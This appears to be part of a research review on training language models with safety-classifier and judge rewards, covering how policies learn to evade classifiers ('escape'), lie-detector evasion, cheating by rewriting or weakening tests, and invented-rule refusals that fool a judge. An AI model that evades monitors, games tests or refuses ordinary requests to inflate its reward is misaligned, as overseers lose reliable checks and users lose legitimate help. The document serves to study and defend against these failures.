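Jev's 30 confident errors on the human-labelled test answers were all missed harm, so training could exploit only one kind of confident error.

Other classifiers missed many of the same answers as Jev. The researchers set the thresholds so that each classifier would send 19.4 per cent of answers to a second judge. At those thresholds, Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 answers that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3 were independent, the two classifiers would have missed only about three of the same answers.

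Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found an even stronger overlap when they used Jev to mark essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96 per cent of the verdicts from three language models made the same mistake, whereas 50 per cent would be expected if the errors were independent.

This overlap may arise because some answers are hard to judge, rather than because the judges share a flaw. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against attempts to get around a model's safety training. In pairs of defences that did not include a guard model, the difficulty of eliciting each harmful behaviour accounted for 71 per cent of the correlation between the defences' failures. Whatever the cause, adding either classifier would catch only about half of Jev's confident misses.

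Updating Jev didn't remove the weakness. The next version confidently missed 29 harmful answers and again had no confident false alarms.

### The probability reward: concentration

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the whole harm reward, including the four with a helpfulness term on other prompts. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, while the share rose in nine. Measured with gpt-oss, the amount fell in 10.

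The next table gives the amount at the start and end of each Llama run except the three extra ones. All figures are percentages of answers to harmful prompts.

| Reward on Llama | Qwen3Guard, run 1 | Qwen3Guard, run 2 | gpt-oss, run 1 | gpt-oss, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Probability with helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.84 → 0.45 |
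| Binary | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| Delegation | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.92 → 1.19 |
| Second judge only | 1.67 → 2.71 | 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17 | 1.41 → 1.29 |
| WildGuard | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

In the second run with the plain probability reward, the share rose from 12.5 to 32.1 per cent. A developer who watched only this share would probably have stopped the run, even though missed harm was falling.

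### The binary reward: escape

The binary rule used the same judge and question, but rounded each probability to a pass or a fail at 0.5. With this rule, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, the only significant rises by Qwen3Guard's labels. Total harm still fell, but in the first run only from 17.1 to 16.5 per cent of answers.

HarmBench, the usual safety benchmark, didn't reveal the problem. The original Llama model complied with 28.7 per cent of the benchmark's harmful requests, while the two binary models complied with 16.3 and 16.7 per cent. StrongREJECT, a similar test, showed only a weak sign of it. The harm score rose from 0.018 for the original model to 0.021 and 0.022 for the binary models, an increase too small to cause alarm alongside the HarmBench result.

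The calculation for the lock prompt explains some of the increase, because answers that pass gain the probability that flagged answers lose. But if every prompt had drawn the same mix of answers as in the first 50 steps, removing all the flagged harm would have raised passed harm in the first binary run from 2.4 to only about 2.8 per cent. It reached 3.9 per cent while most of the flagged harm remained. This redistribution could explain more of the rise if the flagged answers were concentrated on a few prompts.

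### Sparse signals and lost differences

Lee and colleagues suggest that binary rewards give GRPO few learning signals and make those few too large. Under the binary rule, all eight answers to a harmful prompt received the same reward in 92 per cent of groups, so those groups gave the policy no signal about harm. Under the probability rule, this happened in 70 to 75 per cent of groups. With about 13 harmful prompts per step, rewards differed within an average of one group per step under the binary rule, compared with three or four under the probability rule.

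Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers. If each answer is safe with probability $p$, it is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

At $p=0.5$ the chance is 99 per cent, but at 0.01 or 0.99 it is 8 per cent. In their runs with binary safety rewards, half of the groups contained only unsafe answers. To get a signal from such groups, they also trained the model to imitate a written safe answer. In one comparison, this raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts during training from 24 to 50 per cent.

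The second part of the proposed explanation is less convincing. In groups with any signal, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the binary rule and 0.06 under the probability rule, so Lee and colleagues call the binary signal oversized. But according to their appendix, they normalised the rewards within each group, using the defaults of the training library TRL. The default formula, given in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, divides by the group's standard deviation, so the overall size of the differences cancels out. The size would matter in Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops this division, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

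Suppose seven refusals each have a harm probability of 0.01 and one harmful answer has 0.95. The probability rule gives each refusal a reward of 0.99 and the harmful answer 0.05, while the binary rule gives them 1 and 0. Under both rules, the harmful answer has an advantage of −2.65.

The rules differ when the judge confidently passes the harmful answer. If the judge gives that answer a harm probability of 0.05, the binary rule gives all eight answers a reward of 1, and the group has no effect on training. The probability rule gives the harmful answer 0.95 and the refusals 0.99. After normalisation, the harmful answer's advantage is again −2.65, so training makes that answer less likely even though the judge rates it 95 per cent likely to be safe. The probability rule can therefore reduce harm inside the blind spot as long as Jev gives the missed answers slightly higher harm probabilities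 than refusals.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) warns that dividing by a very small standard deviation can amplify updates too much. The amplification helps in this example, but it would penalize a harmless answer with a slightly raised probability just as strongly. It could also amplify noise among eight refusals. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation or try rewards with three or five levels, which would show how much detail a judge's score needs.

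Another possible cause is the reward on the other 60 per cent of prompts, which discouraged refusals under every rule. This may have made the model more likely to comply with harmful prompts too, and the binary rule may have done less to prevent that because so few groups of answers to harmful prompts were useful.

The second judge's yes-or-no verdicts partly support the idea that the form of the reward matters. When they were the whole harm reward, 87 to 88 per cent of groups on Llama had no signal and, by Qwen3Guard's labels, passed harm rose in both runs, though not significantly. On Qwen, passed harm fell slightly in both runs. The binary version of Jev never ran on Qwen, so the clearest case of escape comes from two runs of one model.

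### A rise on health prompts

The researchers later divided the harmful prompts by topic. On medical and mental-health prompts, the binary rule increased passed harm by 5.2 and 6.7 points. On the remaining prompts, the increases were 1.1 and 1.2 points, and neither was significant.

Only about a tenth of the harmful prompts were on health topics, so they contributed roughly 0.5 and 0.7 points to the overall rises of 1.5 and 1.7. Most of the increase came from other prompts, though the change on those was smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

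The health result is also fragile. It compares 54 to 59 prompts in the early period with about 200 in the late one, and the researchers chose the split after seeing the data. Labels from gpt-oss showed no significant change on health prompts. Qwen3Guard may rate some borderline medical advice as unsafe when other judges rate it as safe.

### Escape under a probability reward

Keeping the probability didn't prevent escape with every judge. When WildGuard supplied the reward, the share of answers that were harmful but that WildGuard confidently passed barely changed according to Qwen3Guard's labels. According to gpt-oss's labels, it rose in both runs and significantly in one, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent. In that run, harmful answers fell from roughly 10 to 3 per cent of all answers, but the proportion of them that WildGuard confidently passed rose from a tenth to two thirds.

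Most of these answers began with a refusal and then complied with the request. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late examples unsafe, so a study that used only that reference judge would have missed the pattern. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on training another safety classifier, also lists answers that first refuse and then comply among its genuine errors. A classifier that gives too much weight to the opening refusal will reward this kind of answer.

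StrongREJECT scores support the gpt-oss result. They rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031, while HarmBench scores again improved substantially. But no human checked the WildGuard answers, so the study doesn't establish how many of the 310 were harmful.

An experiment in mathematics gives stronger evidence that a probability reward can fail. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models with GRPO, using a judge's calibrated probability that a solution was correct as the reward. With one judge, the share of held-out answers accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent over 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Wrong answers that the judge accepted therefore rose from at most 57 per cent of all answers to at least 66 per cent, which is escape in the safety study's terms.

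Wang used no KL penalty, and the task was different. A model that can't solve a problem has no easy way to earn the reward honestly, but any chat model can refuse a harmful request. Being able to refuse may partly explain why missed harm fell under Jev's probability reward. Within each family of judges that Wang tested, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers after training, so the judge's quality matters as well as the form of the reward.

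### Sending uncertain answers to a second judge

Under the delegation rule, gpt-4o-mini judged the answers that Jev was uncertain about. On Llama, it labelled 62 to 72 per cent of the harmful answers in this group as harmful and so removed their reward. The final HarmBench results were not clearly better than with Jev alone, and the models refused more harmless requests.

Delegation leaves the blind spot unchecked, but having the second judge check Jev's confident verdicts too would have helped little. gpt-4o-mini later scored answers on which Jev was confident and gave the same verdict on 97 to 98 per cent of them. Human annotators found 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and gpt-4o-mini caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one, the same one.

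Among the uncertain answers, gpt-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 that the annotators labelled harmful, but it also flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 and flagged 26 per cent of the harmless ones. A better second judge would therefore cause fewer false alarms during training, though it would cost more.

### Refusals and quality

The next table gives results at the end of training. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The last column shows how often, on ordinary instructions, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers over the starting model's, so 50 means no change. Each pair of figures gives the percentages for the two runs.

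| Model and reward | HarmBench attacks that succeed | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Llama, probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Llama, probability with helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Llama, binary | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Llama, delegation | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
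| Llama, WildGuard | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Qwen, probability with helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

The plain probability reward made both models less useful. Llama's answers to ordinary instructions shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283, because a short answer that didn't refuse could earn the full reward. Adding a helpfulness score on the other prompts restored most of the lost quality and kept attack success low. It did not solve over-refusal, and one Qwen model refused 70 per cent of the difficult harmless requests after training, compared with 18 per cent before.

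Two runs with the same settings often gave very different results. For example, the two WildGuard models refused 59 and 20 per cent of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Results also changed sharply within a run. In one of the Llama runs that relied entirely on the second judge, HarmBench attacks succeeded 73 per cent of the time at step 100, 2 per cent at step 200 and 8 per cent at step 300. A single final score is therefore weak evidence of which reward is better.

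### What the human audit found

Two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had classified as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only eight of these (13.3 per cent, with an interval from 5 to 23 per cent). The main results count an answer as harmful if Qwen3Guard classified it as unsafe. That applied to 18 of the 60 answers, and the annotators found two of those harmful.

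Qwen3Guard therefore seems to overstate passed harm by a factor of seven to nine. If only one in nine of its cases was real in the main Llama run too, passed harm at the end of that run would be about 0.06 per cent of answers rather than 0.54. The direction of the trend would be the same if the overstatement stayed constant during training, but the audit covered only the end of two runs, so it can't show whether the overstatement changed.

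The human labels are uncertain too. Cohen's kappa for the annotators' agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 60 suspect answers, 33 per cent were called harmful by at least one annotator, and the annotators never agreed that a confidently passed answer was harmful. When they disagreed, the final label came from one designated annotator. The 10 cases that the stronger judges mostly missed are therefore borderline, and they are poor evidence that such judges overlook obvious harm.

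Neither the binary runs nor the WildGuard runs had an audit. The evidence for escape in both comes from automatic judges, and in one of these cases the two judges disagree.

### A procedure for validating a judge

Lee and colleagues turned their checks into a procedure with four stages:

1. Before training, fix the judge's questions and choose the confidence threshold on labelled answers.
2. Test the judge on other labelled answers, to see whether it mostly misses harm or raises false alarms, and whether other classifiers make the same errors.
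3. Train a policy with the reward and compare the amount of passed harm early and late in the run. A significant fall counts as a pass and a significant rise as escape. If neither occurs, or if a second reference judge finds a significant rise, the run goes to the next stage.
4. Have people label answers from the end of training.

After a version update, developers would repeat the second and third stages and check that the threshold still meets the rule. For a new judge, they would repeat all four stages. Rescoring all 4,324 test answers with the new version of Jev cost 14 US cents, so the second stage is cheap to repeat. The third stage is harder to repeat because each training run took about six hours on one high-end processor.

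The researchers set all of these criteria except the threshold rule after seeing the results. The procedure fits the 23 runs because the researchers used those runs to design it, and it still needs to be tested on a judge and a policy that they didn't use. The result of the third stage also depends on which reference judge is used. With Qwen3Guard alone, neither WildGuard run would have shown a significant rise.

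### A binary flag without a helpfulness reward

None of the six rules rewarded helpfulness on harmful prompts. Under the binary rule, a refusal and a harmful answer that the classifier missed both earned 1, as under the flat-topped safety reward in TARS. The experiment therefore tests what happens when the classifier's flag determines the entire reward. It does not test a full gate, in which an answer that passes the classifier also earns its helpfulness reward.

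A full gate can give missed harm a higher reward than a refusal, as in the lock example. The rises of 1.5 and 1.7 points may therefore be smaller than those a full gate would cause with the same judge. They could also be larger, because a graded helpfulness reward would leave fewer groups without a signal.

The study's two measures, the share and the amount, cover only harmful prompts. On harmless and borderline prompts, the reward depended on whether the model refused and, under one rule, on how helpful the answer was, but not on whether it was harmful. If a model trained this way began giving dangerous detail in answers to borderline prompts, neither measure would change. Testing a full gate would require a helpfulness reward on every prompt, a harm check on every answer and both measures across the whole prompt pool.

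## Evidence from detectors of cheating, lying and unsafe tool use

Researchers have rarely tested whether models learn to evade a full gate on harm. The closest evidence comes from five studies of detectors and judges that look for other faults, such as lying to a user or cheating on a programming task. In each study, the verdict changed either the reward or the label used to train a reward model.

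### Checks that recognise only one form of a fault

An agent is a language model that can operate software tools, for example to delete files or send email. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. For malicious requests, a rule withheld the reward from any answer containing the marker that opens a tool call. They found that the model could still try to call tools without writing the marker, so they also trained a classifier to recognise refusals and multiplied the reward by its verdict. An answer to a malicious request then earned a reward only if it had no marker and clearly refused.

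The paper doesn't report how often the model made these unmarked attempts or whether any would have run a tool, and it doesn't compare training with and without the classifier. The attempts may not have been an adaptation to the rule. Under the marker check alone, an unmarked attempt earns the same reward as a refusal, so by the odds formula, training would make both more common without changing the ratio between them.

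Requiring a refusal is stricter than forbidding a marker, because it also rules out unsafe answers in forms nobody anticipated. But it works only for requests the model should refuse, and it might pass an answer that refuses and then complies, as WildGuard did in Lee and colleagues' runs. With both checks, a 7-billion-parameter model handled 99.2 per cent of the researchers' malicious test prompts correctly, up from 0.9 per cent. Its score on BFCL, a public test of ordinary tool use, fell from 95.3 to 84.3, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 95.5 to 68.5.

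Sha and colleagues chose the reward by type of prompt, so an unsafe answer that the check missed got no extra reward for being helpful. Their case shows that a narrow check can leave a fault in place, but not how much a gated helpfulness reward would amplify it.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, measured what happens when cheating that a monitor misses keeps its full reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and returns a solution and the program that tests it. The reward depends only on whether the solution passes the returned test, so the model can cheat by changing the test or the problem. The monitor detected every test that the model rewrote to accept anything, but no other form of cheating.

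Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7 per cent of attempts, and the monitor would have caught fewer than half of these. Training with a penalty on flagged attempts eliminated the form of cheating that the monitor recognised. But cheating by removing one of the test's conditions rose from 1.6 per cent of attempts to about 26 per cent, an example of what Lee and colleagues call escape. The size of the penalty made little difference.

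A missed cheat earned the same reward as an honest solution, so the odds formula predicts no change in the ratio between them on any single puzzle. However, the model initially solved only about 60 per cent of puzzles in a version where it couldn't cheat. On a puzzle it can almost never solve, cheating is nearly the only way to earn a reward, which could explain much of the rise. Like Wang's mathematics problems, the puzzles have no equivalent of refusing a harmful request.

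Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in six small tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one task, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged three of the four rewarded words, and when flagged answers were penalized, the model consistently used the fourth. The researchers deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which a penalty fails in this way, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice.

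### How much recall a lie detector needs

A monitor that catches all of one kind of fault and none of another is an extreme case. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) varied a detector's recall by moving its threshold. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the deceptive answer denies a known problem.

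The detector was a simple statistical classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored the trained policy's answers using the original model's activations on them, so the policy could affect the score only by changing its text. In that respect the detector resembles a separate safety classifier.

Simulated labellers chose between truthful and deceptive answers, and a reward model learned from their choices. A missed lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. By the paper's formula, the labellers chose a lie over the truth 73 per cent of the time if the lie was missed and 12 per cent if it was caught. The paper's text gives about 5 per cent for caught lies, which doesn't match the formula. A full gate creates the same order of rewards when harmful help is more useful than safe help.

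If the detector has recall $t$, the average lie is worth

$$-t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t.$$

This is more than the truth's value of 1 only if $t$ is below one third. A policy that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest at any higher recall. The results were very different when Cundy and Gleave trained with GRPO:

| Training method | Detector recall | Deceptive answers after training |
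|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model gave deceptive answers 22 per cent of the time. At a recall of 57 per cent, an average lie is worth 0.29, much less than the truth, so the policy must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed. Almost all of the policy's answers did score below the detector's threshold. The paper gives different figures, between 60 and 75 per cent, for the recall at which policies switch from mostly deceptive to mostly honest.

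Catching more lies meant raising more false alarms. The detector caught about 68 per cent of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of truthful answers, and 91 per cent when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent. To catch more than 99 per cent, it had to flag over 10 per cent of truthful answers. In the main experiment, a careful labeller reviewed every flagged answer, so false alarms cost money but did not lower the reward for truthful answers.

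A safety gate usually has no such reviewer. Cundy and Gleave also tried a version without one, in which a truthful answer that the detector flagged received a reward of −1. When the detector's recall was between 50 and 90 per cent, the results were similar to those with a reviewer. Above 90 per cent, where false alarms became common, deception rose again, and one policy trained at 95 per cent recall lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms gave the reward model more information about what the detector reacts to. This version is closer to a safety gate, and its results, though preliminary, suggest that developers can't simply keep lowering the detector's threshold.

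### Why exploration mattered

With DPO, fewer than 25 per cent of answers were deceptive at realistic levels of recall. DPO doesn't test whether new wordings would earn more reward, whereas the GRPO runs scored eight new answers to each question, which gave the policy many chances to find wordings that did. A developer who already has a dataset of preference pairs could use DPO for safety and avoid this search. Reinforcement learning includes the search, so a reward gate can't avoid it.

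The reward model also limited evasion, because it had to learn from examples which lies the detector missed. A detector with 57 per cent recall misses about 26,000 of 60,000 lies, while one with 95 per cent recall misses 3,000. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training another reward model on the exact value of each answer instead of the labellers' choices. This model could distinguish missed from caught lies more easily, and GRPO then needed a recall of about 75 per cent to produce honest policies, up from about 60 per cent.

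Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90 per cent, but a safety gate may need more because it applies the classifier's output directly to every sampled answer, without a second model that might fail to learn the classifier's blind spots. Training can't reinforce a harmful answer that the classifier misses until the policy produces one, so a rare blind spot may go unexploited in a short run.

### Accurate judges that training still exploited

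A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set may also be a poor predictor of how it will perform during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges of similar accuracy that led to very different policies. They used gpt-oss-120b, one of Lee and colleagues' two reference judges, to score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Each small judge supplied the reward for GRPO training, and gpt-oss-120b scored the resulting policies.

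The next table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies had changed by late in training.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement before policy training | Late reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, direct score with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
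| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose |

In the runs where the reference scores fell, the training judge's scores kept rising, in most cases to the maximum of 9. Larger judges that gave direct scores delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Using a graded reward, the average of the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities, did not prevent it either.

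After 700 to 1,000 steps, the scores of the policies trained with the copied-reasoning judges rose sharply, but their answers had not improved. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama model. In all of them, the model refused an ordinary request, cited invented rules and added text claiming that the refusal was correct. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, failed to detect this strategy even after the researchers changed its instructions to target it. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's.

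This experiment had no safety flag or veto, so it provides little evidence about missed harm. It does show a weakness in the helpfulness reward that a gate would not correct, since these refusals would pass a harm classifier and keep their inflated reward.

It also shows the danger of relying on one reference judge. The judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably shared some of its blind spots, so a policy that exploited one of those judges could exploit gpt-oss-120b too. For the same reason, developers who use one large model both to label data for a safety classifier and to check the trained policy could fail to notice that the policy exploits the classifier.

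### Training a detector against an adversary

Developers can also retrain a detector on answers that have got past it. Meta did something similar when it updated its reward models between rounds of Llama 2-Chat training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced answers that got past the detector before training the policy they wanted to keep.

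Researchers trained one language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A classifier called the Auditor learned to separate the Hacker's exploits from good answers. It read the reward model's internal activations instead of the text, and in the standard setting it was updated once for every five Hacker updates. The researchers also stored past exploits that the Auditor still missed, so it would keep learning from them.

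They then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy with the reward

$$r \cdot a^{\gamma},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $a$ is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the gate. With $\gamma=1$, an answer with $a=0.9$ keeps 90 per cent of its reward and one with $a=0.3$ keeps 30 per cent. With $\gamma=3$, they keep 73 and 3 per cent, so a larger $\gamma$ makes this soft gate behave more like a hard one. The best setting was 2 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and for excessive length, and 3 for cheating on programming tests. Stronger gates reduced these faults further but began to suppress good answers.

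At these settings, genuine answers with high scores kept between 78 and 82 per cent of their reward on average, while exploits kept between 5 and 7 per cent, although the two groups' raw scores were almost equal. These averages may hide a few exploits that kept nearly all their reward. If the Auditor missed 5 exploits in 100 and removed all reward from the rest, exploits would keep about 5 per cent on average, but training would strongly reinforce the five it missed. The Auditor's actual error rates were between 4 and 9 per cent.

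The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The fourth column shows PPO with a reward model that the researchers had retrained once on the Hacker's answers.

| Fault | Before PPO | PPO | PPO, retrained reward model | PPO, Auditor gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

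Retraining the reward model achieved much of the improvement, and the gate added more. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gate's advantage to continuous auditing, and argue that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a reward model retrained only once. But the Auditor was also fixed while the policy trained, so the same argument applies to it. Its advantage may instead come from something else, such as reading the reward model's activations. The results don't separate the remaining exploits into those the Auditor caught and those it missed, so they can't show whether the policy shifted toward exploits the Auditor misses. Cheating on programming tests still rose to almost five times its starting rate.

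When the researchers reduced the weight of the pressure on the Hacker to evade the Auditor from 0.5 to 0.1, the policy they trained afterwards cheated on 29.6 per cent of programming tests instead of 18.4 per cent. But an Auditor trained on one kind of fault didn't always recognise another. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length separated good programs from cheating ones only slightly better than chance. A safety classifier hardened against one kind of harm might also remain weak on others.

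This method is also hard to use for safety because it is designed to detect answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Instructions for a crime may deserve a high helpfulness score because they are clear and complete. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not catch faults that come from the preference data. A retrained harm classifier, like Meta's, would still depend on someone recognising the missed harm.

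### Where a KL penalty helped

In the lie-detector experiments, when recall was about 68 per cent and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ was below 0.05, roughly 90 per cent of the answers were undetected lies. The rate of deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. At a recall of 91 per cent, $\beta$ made much less difference. With a very small $\beta$, the answers also became formulaic, and at 0.001 they all followed the same template.

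Keeping the policy close to its reference model worked there because that model did not lie at a high rate. It is less reliable in other settings. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not stop their policies from exploiting judges that gave direct scores. Ward and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their six small tasks, and undetected cheating still took over. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments without the Auditor, PPO with a KL penalty reduced sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B from 67.6 to 53.8 per cent, but also reduced helpfulness from 79.2 to 70.1.

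A developer who wants the policy to learn a lot can't set $\beta$ very high. Lee and colleagues mainly used 0.001, far below the range that produced honest policies at moderate recall. The two studies may measure divergence differently, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but the divergence penalty probably gives little protection in a typical modern recipe.

### Using the flag outside the reward

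Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's flag to decide which parameters each answer updates. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons, one to keep and one to remove. Unflagged answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the removable set, at double the usual strength. They also update the kept set by itself, using separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat. After training, they delete the removable set.

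On Countdown-Code, the complete model cheated in the way the monitor recognised on up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable neurons, it cheated on 1.6 per cent. Its solve rate on a version of the task that ruled out cheating rose from 60 per cent before training to 79 per cent. When every answer updated both sets of neurons, the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts after one set was deleted, so the larger reduction depended on sorting the updates by whether the monitor had flagged the answer.

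The other forms of cheating did not emerge during GRAFT training on this task. Ward and colleagues suggest that this is because the flagged form still earned its full reward, so the monitor's verdict created no incentive to switch to another form.

Keeping the flag out of the reward doesn't by itself prevent undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues also tried filtering, which leaves flagged answers out of the updates. In the six small tasks, filtering produced mostly undetected cheating, as the penalty did, because the only cheats that training could reinforce were the ones the detector missed.

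GRAFT also has failures. In one small task, the researchers swapped the forms of cheating that the monitor could and couldn't detect, and the final model then cheated about 60 per cent of the time. Once the complete model learned to cheat on every prompt, the remaining neurons had no honest answers to learn from. GRAFT also often did worse on the intended task than training with a penalty. But in the small tasks, its advantage in cheating rates held even when the monitor randomly missed half or more of the cheating it could normally detect.

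Ward and colleagues tested a version for supervised training. They trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming work, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When they instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent. The result is narrow because, without that instruction, most of the methods had low cheating rates and the differences between them were unclear. Each method also had only one training run.

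No one in these studies applied GRAFT to harmful answers, and doing so would raise new problems. Training would still reward the complete model for flagged harmful answers, so until developers deleted the removable neurons, they would have a model that had become better at producing such answers. GRAFT prevents training from adding a fault but doesn't teach the right response, so a chat model that already answers some dangerous requests would still need a reward for refusing them. In the six small tasks, Ward and colleagues combined GRAFT with a penalty, which they applied only when training the neurons they meant to keep.

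Developers can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to check the finished model. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, but it works only if the held-out detector catches what the training detector misses. On Countdown-Code, if a developer had set GRAFT aside and compared the other methods by reward and the training monitor's flags, they would have picked a penalised model that cheated on 28 per cent of attempts.

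The detector used in training may still help to distinguish lies from truthful answers afterwards. Many lies from the policy trained at 57 per cent recall scored just low enough to pass but much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. Under a yes-or-no verdict, reducing the score further earns no extra reward once an answer passes. If the reward used the detector's score directly, training might also erase the remaining gap between lies and truthful answers.
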